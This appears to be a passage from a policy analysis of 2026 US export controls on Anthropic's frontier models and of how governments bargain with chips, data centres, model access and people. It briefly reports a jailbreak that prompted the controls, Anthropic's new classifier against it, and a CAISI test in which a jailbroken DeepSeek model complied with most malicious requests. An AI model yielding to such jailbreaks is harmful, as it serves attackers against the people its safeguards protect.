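Lutnick sent such a list on 26 June. A second letter dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. More than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, regained access to the model this way. Lutnick cited "significant progress" in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

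The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is odd because an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed preclearance.

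| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos 5 to defend their networks were therefore last in line for access. Export controls no longer blocked them, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which domestic and international partners to add. Axios noted that the Commerce Department could withdraw access again whenever it chose.

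### What allies asked for

The European Union had first tried to get the model from Anthropic itself. It wanted to study what the model meant for Europe, Reuters reported. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later because of the export letter, according to Chatham House.

The G7 summit at Evian opened three days after the letter. Delegates raised the "trusted partners" scheme with Lutnick. The scheme was meant to help its members strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China.

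French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in America's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any time. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took a softer line at a lunch with technology executives. She praised American efforts to make AI firms act responsibly and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models, since "our financial systems are interconnected" and, by implication, exposed to the same dangers. Going by Stargardter's report, neither leader publicly offered anything in exchange.

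The leaders at Evian did not publish an agreement on the scheme. In their joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also agreed to share data and work towards common methods for evaluating models, according to Bitter (2026) in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Bitter also reports that the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country, and one from India, joined the session alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bitter takes the guest list as a sign that the other members wanted American models but also wanted to depend on them less.

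Politicians in Europe publicly drew the second conclusion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when access was cut off.

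Kerry compares the reaction to the one after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which broke while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since struck down two arrangements for transferring data to the United States. Kerry expects the Anthropic cutoff to hurt the administration's programme for exporting American AI in a similar way. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but it is too early to measure the damage. Kerry counts some 135 government-funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but the ambition was already widespread, and we can't determine from this count how much the June letter added to it.

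By early July the Commission was looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, pointed out that the Commission already had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second supplier helps if Anthropic refuses, but offers little protection against Washington, which has the same legal power over both companies. An EU delegation was meanwhile in the United States to plan a dialogue expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. "Our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation," Regnier told Axios. By contrast, Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, wanted trusted partners to help shape the controls instead of having them imposed.

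### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

On the day Mythos 5 returned to American institutions, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and gave only a few customers access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that the limited preview came "at their request".

It is less clear how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI described its customers as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it told the government who they were. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 names. In a memo quoted by Park, Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo should carry more weight than the company's public wording, because Altman was telling employees how the release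 would work.

OpenAI did not want the arrangement to last. It objected that government access processes keep good tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners, and described the preview as the strongest path to broad release within weeks. OpenAI had not received an export letter, but Anthropic had recently declined a request to pause a release and had then lost two products for more than two weeks. In the simple model of refusal, OpenAI had reason to set q, the chance of punishment, much higher than it would have in May. Fear may not have been its only motive, since it also described a phased release as a sensible precaution for a model with stronger cyber abilities.

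In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. The White House (2026) describes a system in which government and industry report flaws, check them and decide which to patch first. Its announcement contains nothing about choosing who may use a model.

According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar programme for OpenAI's cyber model, would need explicit government approval for their partner lists, and that Gold Eagle would give the White House the job of approving them. A White House official denied this, saying that participation was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

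The evidence for some kind of approval is fairly good, since CNBC had two sources and the GPT-5.6 release had already worked in much the same way. The evidence that Gold Eagle is responsible is weaker, because CNBC attributed that to one unnamed person and the executive order covers the clearinghouse and the selection of partners in different sections. Retellings of the story call for some caution, since Quartz's wrongly described Fable 5 as still restricted.

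Kessler's testimony helps to reconcile the official account with the press reports. Asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. No published rule requires a developer to have its partners approved, but a developer that goes ahead without approval risks a letter like Anthropic's. The framework is therefore much less voluntary in practice than in law.

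### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

Kessler's threat depends on treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export, although the model never leaves its server. No court has yet tested that reading of the law.

The bureau's past statements support the view that no export has taken place. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau excludes cloud software from the export rules based on advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology does not reveal it, and a person chatting with a model sees less of the underlying technology than someone glancing at a blueprint.

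Commerce also has to show that its controls cover the model. American law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify one. The Biden administration had written a rule covering model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. The Harvard Law Review essay raises a further defence for Anthropic, an exemption for widely disseminated software; Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days.

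The letter relied on two legal provisions, neither of which fit it well. The first covers military intelligence users in named countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities provide a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for extending the provision to all countries. The second lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had first completed the interagency consultation and public notice that they believe the statute requires.

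Commerce still has legal arguments. Congress gave it power over emerging technologies because lists of controlled items lag behind inventions, and renting out a model that can write attack code might be as dangerous as handing it over. The department could also argue, as Rozenshtein has raised, that it was controlling harmful answers, although the letter named the models themselves. Sanctions law is another possible basis, since it covers transactions with foreigners and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But it exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

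The challengers have the better case on the text, but they may never get a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. If a court dismisses the case because the controls are gone, the department can send another letter on the same legal theory. As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

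### Was access traded for anything?

Clearly, other governments wanted the models and Washington controlled them. But the episode counts as a trade only if access was also tied to a foreign concession.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, gave the official explanation in July. He told Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, that the restrictions were meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries while the government found a safe way to release the technology. The sequence of events fits this explanation. The letter came a day after a report of a jailbreak, and access returned after the company had changed its safeguards. The known conditions for lifting the controls applied to Anthropic, not to any foreign state. Fable 5 also came back everywhere at once, including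 in countries that had conceded nothing, which would be strange if the government had been trading access for concessions.

There are reasons to doubt that security was the only motive. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calling the order "baffling" because it cut off close allies while the government was loosening controls on chip sales to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that, a week after the letter, Trump said Anthropic was not a security threat and had "behaved very responsibly". Others asked why Commerce had singled out a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court, a question raised in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Sacks denied any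 connection. These objections may show that the policy was improvised, or even that officials wanted to discipline one company, but they do not show that Washington was asking foreign governments for anything.

The best circumstantial evidence of a trade is the timing of Europe's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals without China. The EU and several European governments joined in late June, while Washington was still blocking their access to the models, and the controls ended within days. Helberg, who described the cutoff as a security measure, runs the initiative, so he was also recruiting the allies the cutoff affected. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a "transactional approach to alliances".

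Europe's need for chips and minerals explains the EU's signing better than a trade for access to Mythos does, unless documents or testimony show a private understanding. Axios does not report that anyone promised Mythos in return for a signature. The timing also fits a trade poorly, because the EU signed and still did not have Mythos 5 in early July, while Fable 5 returned to signatories and non-signatories alike.

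On the evidence so far, the June order was a security measure with diplomatic side effects. It gave Washington leverage once allies had to ask for an exemption, and Mythos 5 remained a source of leverage after the controls ended because officials still had a say in which foreign partners could join. The EU and the United States could now negotiate a trade in their planned dialogue, which puts access to models on the same agenda as chips. An agreement that paired European access to Mythos with a change to the EU's digital laws would explicitly tie access to a policy concession. Regnier's insistence that those laws are not negotiable suggests that Brussels has already considered that Washington might ask for such a change.

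## What happens when chips, data centres and export licences are traded between governments?

Chevron has worked in Venezuela for about a century. It has needed Washington's permission to stay since 2019, when the United States sanctioned PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. In November 2022, on the day President Nicolás Maduro's government resumed talks with the opposition, the Treasury licensed Chevron to pump oil at its joint ventures with PDVSA and sell it in the United States. In February 2025 President Trump announced that he would end the licence, complaining about Venezuela's elections and its slowness in taking back deported migrants. That July, days after the two countries exchanged prisoners, Chevron reportedly received a new licence, whose terms the Treasury did not publish.

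American forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The next month, the Treasury licensed Chevron and four European companies to operate in Venezuela after "sweeping legal reforms" there, according to The Middle East Observer's *US Licenses Chevron, BP, Shell, Eni and Repsol to Resume Operations* (2026). Fonseca's *Chevron Commits US$7 Billion to Venezuelan Heavy Oil* (2026) reports that in September Chevron announced a five-year, $7 billion expansion with a target of 600,000 barrels a day. The announcement followed a Trump oil deal that gives the Pentagon a stake in the profits, according to PBS News' *U.S. oil giant Chevron confirms it will expand operations in Venezuela* (2026).

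Until Maduro's capture this was a trade, because the president named the foreign government's conduct as his reason for withdrawing the licence. The 2026 licences are harder to call a bargain, since a government whose leader has just been seized has little room to refuse. Chevron gained oil and a way to recover old debts. In return it accepted limits on its dealings with its own business partner. The 2022 licence barred it from paying Venezuela taxes or royalties and from selling the joint ventures' oil anywhere but the United States. Chevron also had to invest for decades on permission that the Treasury could cancel in weeks. *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* (Martinez, 2026) notes that PDVSA is still under sanctions and that the oil reaches the United States only by licence.

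### Starlink and the tariff talks

The satellite internet company Starlink, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, needs each country's approval to sell its service there. In May 2025 The Washington Post, citing internal State Department messages, reported that American diplomats had been urging governments to approve US satellite firms and often named Starlink. Lesotho licensed the company within weeks of Trump announcing a 50% tariff on its goods. According to one message, Lesotho's government hoped the licence would show goodwill in the trade negotiations.

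In this case the bargaining asset was access to the American market, and a licence for Starlink was a possible concession. The Post found no document in which American officials explicitly offered a lower tariff in exchange for the licence. The case is therefore one of leverage rather than an explicit trade, though a small country facing a 50% tariff would probably see the connection without being told.

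Starlink gained customers, and Lesotho seems to have asked little of it. India licensed Starlink in June 2025, just after tightening its rules for satellite operators to require them to keep data in the country and allow lawful interception. Starlink also became a target for people angry with Washington. The Canadian province of Ontario cancelled a C$100 million Starlink contract in retaliation for American tariffs.

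### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, so the company built a weaker one, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant the licences.

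China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in June that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths. A month later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, referring to the H20 licence, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," and Bessent called the H20 restriction a negotiating chip. Nvidia made a separate bargain in August, when it agreed to pay the US government 15% of revenue.

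The two governments traded export controls more openly that autumn. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, Washington suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, and Beijing suspended its newest controls on rare earths. The White House listed both steps in its account of the agreement.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing performance of the H20 by the measure used in the export rules. In January the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips are made in Taiwan, but they had to pass through the United States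 on their way to China so that the government could charge a 25% import tariff. This has a legal advantage over taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

On present evidence, the H200 licence is better classified as leverage than as a trade. AsiaOne describes it as a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated, which suggests a trade, but neither government has identified a Chinese concession in return for the chip. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had also spent months lobbying for the sales.

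#### Why Beijing turned chips away

China's government has repeatedly discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and the company sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending that October. A 15% share for the American government would have been about $7.5 million.

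The H200 sold much better at first. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25% tariff on that sum would be $600 million, although the taxable value may have been lower. But Beijing restricted these imports as well. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

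The three-part test assumes that a country's demand is unified, but Chinese demand for the chips was split. Chinese companies wanted them badly, but their government wanted the companies to depend less on American suppliers, for the reasons Hirschman gave. Washington could still gain by granting the licence if Beijing valued the option to buy. But since Beijing was keeping the chips in a warehouse, Washington could not count on it to give up much for them.

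#### The Shenzhen summit

On 17 November 2026, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long. Huang had resigned five days earlier over a personal scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Also on 17 November, the company announced a board committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

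The United States tightened its controls in the same week. Chinese companies had been avoiding the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

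The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The bureau normally writes its own rules. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has also led the trade talks with China, and moving the drafting to his department would make it easier to use a control as a bargaining tool. The move could equally mean that the White House no longer trusted the bureau to be strict enough, since CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reported that the cabinet was divided over American chips reaching China.

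Officials said beforehand that Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi and that the talks would concern last year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation as Trump lands for the Shenzhen summit*). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips remained unresolved. A consultant Ng interviewed expected the two sides to begin with farm goods, which are easier to agree on. The countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so both governments have a reason to keep their remaining concessions for the next round.

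The H200 sales show how bargaining can shift a security limit. In 2023 the US government judged a chip with a third of the H200's performance too dangerous to sell to China without a licence. Supporters of the sales gave reasons unrelated to diplomacy, pointing out that Nvidia had newer chips by then and arguing that Chinese developers who used American hardware would have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed on safety grounds, and in January 2026 compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, but Washington went ahead. A frontier developer has no veto over which chips its rivals use, even when that question is central to its view of the risks.

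### Data centres in the Gulf

Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, but they need American chips. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the region, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati technology company G42 would build. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first project on the site is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to operate. The partners promised to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026.

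The Emirates had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Under the May agreement, they agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring their security rules closer to American ones. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

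Export licences were slow to follow the announcement. Commerce issued the first in October 2025, after the Emirates had drawn up plans for matching investment, according to Bloomberg. In November it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. For G42, that was about a third of its annual share under the preliminary terms. Saudi Arabia had meanwhile raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

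The Emirati deal is the clearest case of an AI data centre being traded. The agreement contains both promises, and the home government appears to have waited for progress on one before fulfilling the other. The Saudi case is a little weaker because announcing an investment pledge during the same visit as a chip authorisation mostly shows that the two coincided, not that one was exchanged for the other.

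Such pledges are difficult to value. A government can count investments it would have made anyway, and a ten-year pledge runs longer than two full presidential terms. The Emirates received permission to buy in stages, and each new licence gives Washington another chance to ask for something. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes both Gulf states.

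OpenAI gained a wealthy customer and a large site, which came with conditions on security and customers. American officials wanted US companies to run the data centres, partly to keep the chips out of Chinese hands, and the Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the licences for G42 and Humain. These measures address theft and diversion, but they do not govern which models may run in Abu Dhabi or what tests a model must pass first.

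OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme under which it works with other countries' governments "in coordination with" the US government. When it announced the programme, OpenAI promised to keep improving the safety and security of its models, including physical security at data centres. This general promise is the closest the company's safety policy comes to having a visible role in any of these deals. OpenAI did not publish a condition under which it would withhold a model from the site.

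### The technology deal with Britain

Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, including £22 billion from Microsoft. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced Stargate UK, which was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026 and might grow to 31,000.

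The governments tied the deal to trade from the beginning. Under its text, cooperation takes effect alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. In December Washington suspended the technology deal because it was dissatisfied with Britain's progress on matters such as food standards and its digital services tax. The governments were therefore trading their cooperation, and this is issue linkage in the strict sense because the condition is written into the deal.

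The deal that Washington put on hold also covered safety. It was meant to deepen the partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, which both test frontier models. Officials can keep talking during a suspension, but the dispute over Britain's food rules had put a programme of model testing at risk.

For the data centres, by contrast, the diplomacy was mostly a side effect of commercial planning. The companies had made their own investment plans, and Washington's suspension did not cancel them. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation, neither of which required a decision by the American government. The investments made the deal look larger at signing, but the British government had no means to make OpenAI build, and the US government had not promised to do so.

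The pause also shows that a company can say no without much trouble before it builds a site. The company that paused could also cite the price of electricity as its reason. A company that wanted to leave Abu Dhabi for safety reasons would have to give up a working data centre and embarrass two governments.

### An export programme and a supply-chain club

Bargaining country by country is slow. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program to help groups of companies sell complete AI packages abroad. A package includes chips, data-centre equipment, models, applications and security measures. The companies propose target countries, and the government can support the sale with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Participants must still comply with export controls.

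The programme gives Washington leverage because US officials can choose which packages to support. The order does not require the buying country to make a concession in an unrelated field, so there is no trade yet. It also leaves much of the initiative to industry. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme for foreign-policy ends, not just to approve sales that companies would have made without it. If an Indonesian bank would have bought an American model without official help, that help gives Washington very little influence over Indonesia.

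The more closely the government follows their advice and matches packages to its foreign policy, the less freely the participating companies can choose their customers. An AI developer that considered one country's police a dangerous customer might find that its partners, and the officials financing them, had already chosen that country for the package.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain initiative that several European governments joined in June 2026, has about two dozen member countries. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), members get access to shared investment opportunities, and the framework encourages them to coordinate their export controls. A larger group of 35 countries has signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement", which commits them to little more than a shared vision.

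In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning all 35 Pax Silica members that they cannot also belong to a rival Chinese AI framework. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it says, and it calls Pax Silica a commitment as well as a subscription. Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining both. The United States particularly wants Kazakhstan's cooperation because the country has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, and China has already restricted such minerals in its trade war with the United States.

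If Washington sends the letter and enforces it, countries will be trading membership of China's group for access to Pax Silica. So far the demand is only leverage. The draft was undated, the State Department would not discuss it, and Pax Silica is not binding on its members. Kazakhstan also has some leverage, since expelling it would push its minerals towards China. A country in that position may reasonably wait to see whether Washington follows through.

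Membership can affect AI companies that never took part in the negotiations. If a member falls out with Washington over China, companies that have sold models or built facilities there will face pressure to leave, even if their contracts are sound and their safeguards haven't changed.

### Trump's threat against data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after he met Xi, Trump told reporters that he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump admitted he had not yet told his own officials. He cited competition with China and jobs at home as his reasons, but gave no rate, date or list of companies.

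In September, Trump objected to Google's plan for a large data centre in Finland, saying the company preferred to build there because American permits were too difficult to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). In November, he said his administration would not let a Finnish data centre proceed.

Trump's threat to punish American companies for building data centres abroad contradicts much of the policy described above. The AI Exports Program exists to put American equipment in foreign data centres. Stargate UAE, which Trump helped to announce, is an American-run data centre abroad. Even the rule that took effect the day before the press conference makes it easier for American firms than for others to build in five foreign countries. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil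 and Thailand but, as Morrison Foerster explain, excludes transactions with qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports them.

A year before the data-centre threat, Hughes (2025) argued in *Rule by Deal* that Trump's agreements with individual companies and governments extend presidential power without forming a coherent economic policy. The threat fits that description well. It came shortly after midterm elections in which voters were hostile to the rapid construction of data centres near their homes (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Defends Data Centers*). The timing makes the threat odder still, because keeping the data centres in America would put more of them near those voters.

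The threat is vague, but partners cannot dismiss it. Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) discusses its possible effect on India's $160 billion pipeline of data-centre investment, which includes plans by Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Data-centre operators such as Equinix and Digital Realty are also exposed. They often have to build near their users because distance slows tasks such as processing payments and makes it expensive to move large amounts of data, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026).

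A new tax normally needs an act of Congress, where Trump's party had just lost its majority, so the chance of a general tax is probably low. But the administration can also discourage a single project through the permits, contracts and licences that companies need from it. Trump did not ask Finland or India for anything, so for now the threat is a side effect of domestic industrial policy. It would become a trade if he offered to exempt a country in return for lower tariffs or a promise to keep out Chinese suppliers. Governments that watched the Emirates negotiate will already be thinking about what they could offer.

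### China's draft export controls

China can bargain with AI too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. In June the US Commerce Department had taken almost the opposite position by treating access to Anthropic's models as an export.

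China's Ministry of Commerce said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the ministry adopts a final list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese developer would need a government licence to install a restricted model in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and might have to wait for one even after the model had passed the developer's own safety tests. Beijing would also learn from registrations which foreign customers want which technologies, which is useful in a negotiation. It has not publicly offered a licence in return for a concession, but the draft gives it leverage, as American export law gave Washington leverage before anyone applied that law to a model.

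The timing suggests that Beijing may have wanted new controls to bargain with. It published the draft a month before the Shenzhen summit, and it had already used its controls on rare earths to win relief from American restrictions. But China has been extending its export law for years, and its officials can cite the same worries about misuse and lost advantage that American officials do. The timing alone doesn't show whether bargaining or these worries mattered more.

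### Open-weight models as an alternative

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. This protects one of China's strongest offers to other countries, the capable open-weight models released by developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

Many users have adopted open Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, slightly more than American ones. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is also a member of Pax Silica, so its choice shows that a government gives up little by using a model that nobody can withdraw.

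For the same reason, a released model is a poor bargaining asset. Beijing gains goodwill, foreign users' familiarity with Chinese tools and perhaps some influence over technical standards. The release also reduces what Washington can ask in return for an American licence. But if Beijing required a licence for new open releases and granted it selectively, or told developers to keep their best new models closed, countries that had built on Chinese models would depend on its decisions.

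The developer of an open model can test its safety before release, but afterwards cannot cut off a dangerous user or force anyone to install a better safeguard. A country that chooses an open model to escape foreign pressure therefore also takes on the job of making it safe. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the general concern also applies to American open-weight models.

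### What the AI companies had to accept

Security conditions were common in these deals. Most of them protect chips or decide who may own and operate a data centre.

| Case | Grade | What the company accepted or would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Traded | Licences, and 15% of its revenue from the sales |
| Nvidia's H200, 2026 | Leverage | Approved buyers, security conditions and a route through the United States |
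| Stargate UAE | Traded | Limits on who runs the site, and protection against diversion |
| US–UK deal | Traded between governments; side effect for data centres | No published condition on models |
| AI Exports Program | Leverage | Partners, a target country and export controls |
| Pax Silica | Leverage | Possible loss of customers in countries that also join China's group |
| Threat to tax data centres abroad | Side effect | Higher costs, or building at home |
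| China's draft controls | Leverage | Registration, and licences for restricted deployments abroad |

No developer publicly cited its safety framework as a reason to change the terms of any of these deals, though one may have done so privately. One innocent explanation is that frameworks such as OpenAI's deal with what a model can do, while these negotiations were about buildings, chips and money, and often took place years before anyone knew which models would run on the chips.

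That gap matters most for data centres. A company normally decides whether a model is safe to deploy after training and testing it. By then the host may have paid for the building, the home government may have counted the investment as a diplomatic success, and both will expect the newest model to run there. In the simple model of refusal, the deal raises q before the company estimates h. If OpenAI had written into the Stargate UAE agreement that it could hold back any model that failed its own tests, the Emirates would at least have known that the deal didn't guarantee them every new model.

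## What happens when executives and researchers become the instrument?

A government can send a chief executive abroad, or stop one from leaving, within days, while a data centre takes years to build. Governments have used people from technology companies as envoys to add weight to a visit. They have also detained people or kept them from leaving a country. Even without a plan, an executive can become involved by speaking publicly about a matter under negotiation, and the home government then has to answer for opinions it may not share.

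### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei and a daughter of its founder, while she was changing planes in Vancouver. The United States had requested the arrest under its extradition treaty with Canada. Prosecutors in New York accused her of misleading the bank HSBC in 2013 about Huawei's ties to Skycom, a firm that did business in Iran. They said this had exposed the bank to penalties under American sanctions. On the day of the arrest, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in their trade war over dinner in Buenos Aires. Trump's aides said he had not known about the extradition request.

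Nine days later, Chinese authorities detained two Canadians. Michael Kovrig was a diplomat on leave who worked for the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, and Michael Spavor arranged trips to North Korea. Beijing later charged both with spying. Canada called the detentions arbitrary.

On 11 December, the day a Vancouver judge granted Meng bail, Trump told Reuters, "I would certainly intervene if I thought it was necessary." He gave a trade deal with China and national security as possible reasons. China wanted Meng back and Washington could withdraw its extradition request, so the president had publicly offered to treat her as a bargaining asset. American justice officials insisted that the case was purely about law enforcement, and Canada's foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, warned against politicising extradition. Meng's lawyers argued in court that Trump's remark had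 tainted the proceedings, but the case ended before the judge ruled on it.

There is no good evidence that Washington traded Meng for a commercial concession. The United States and China signed a first trade agreement in January 2020 while she was still on bail in Vancouver. There is much stronger evidence that Beijing linked the Canadians' detention to her case. In June 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, said that ending the extradition could open space to resolve their cases. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, refused a swap because it would encourage more detentions.

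On 24 September 2021, Meng appeared by video before a court in Brooklyn and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges in December 2022 if she kept to its terms. She pleaded not guilty but agreed in a statement of facts that what she had told HSBC was untrue. The United States withdrew its extradition request and she flew home. China put Kovrig and Spavor on a plane the same day, after holding them for more than a thousand days.

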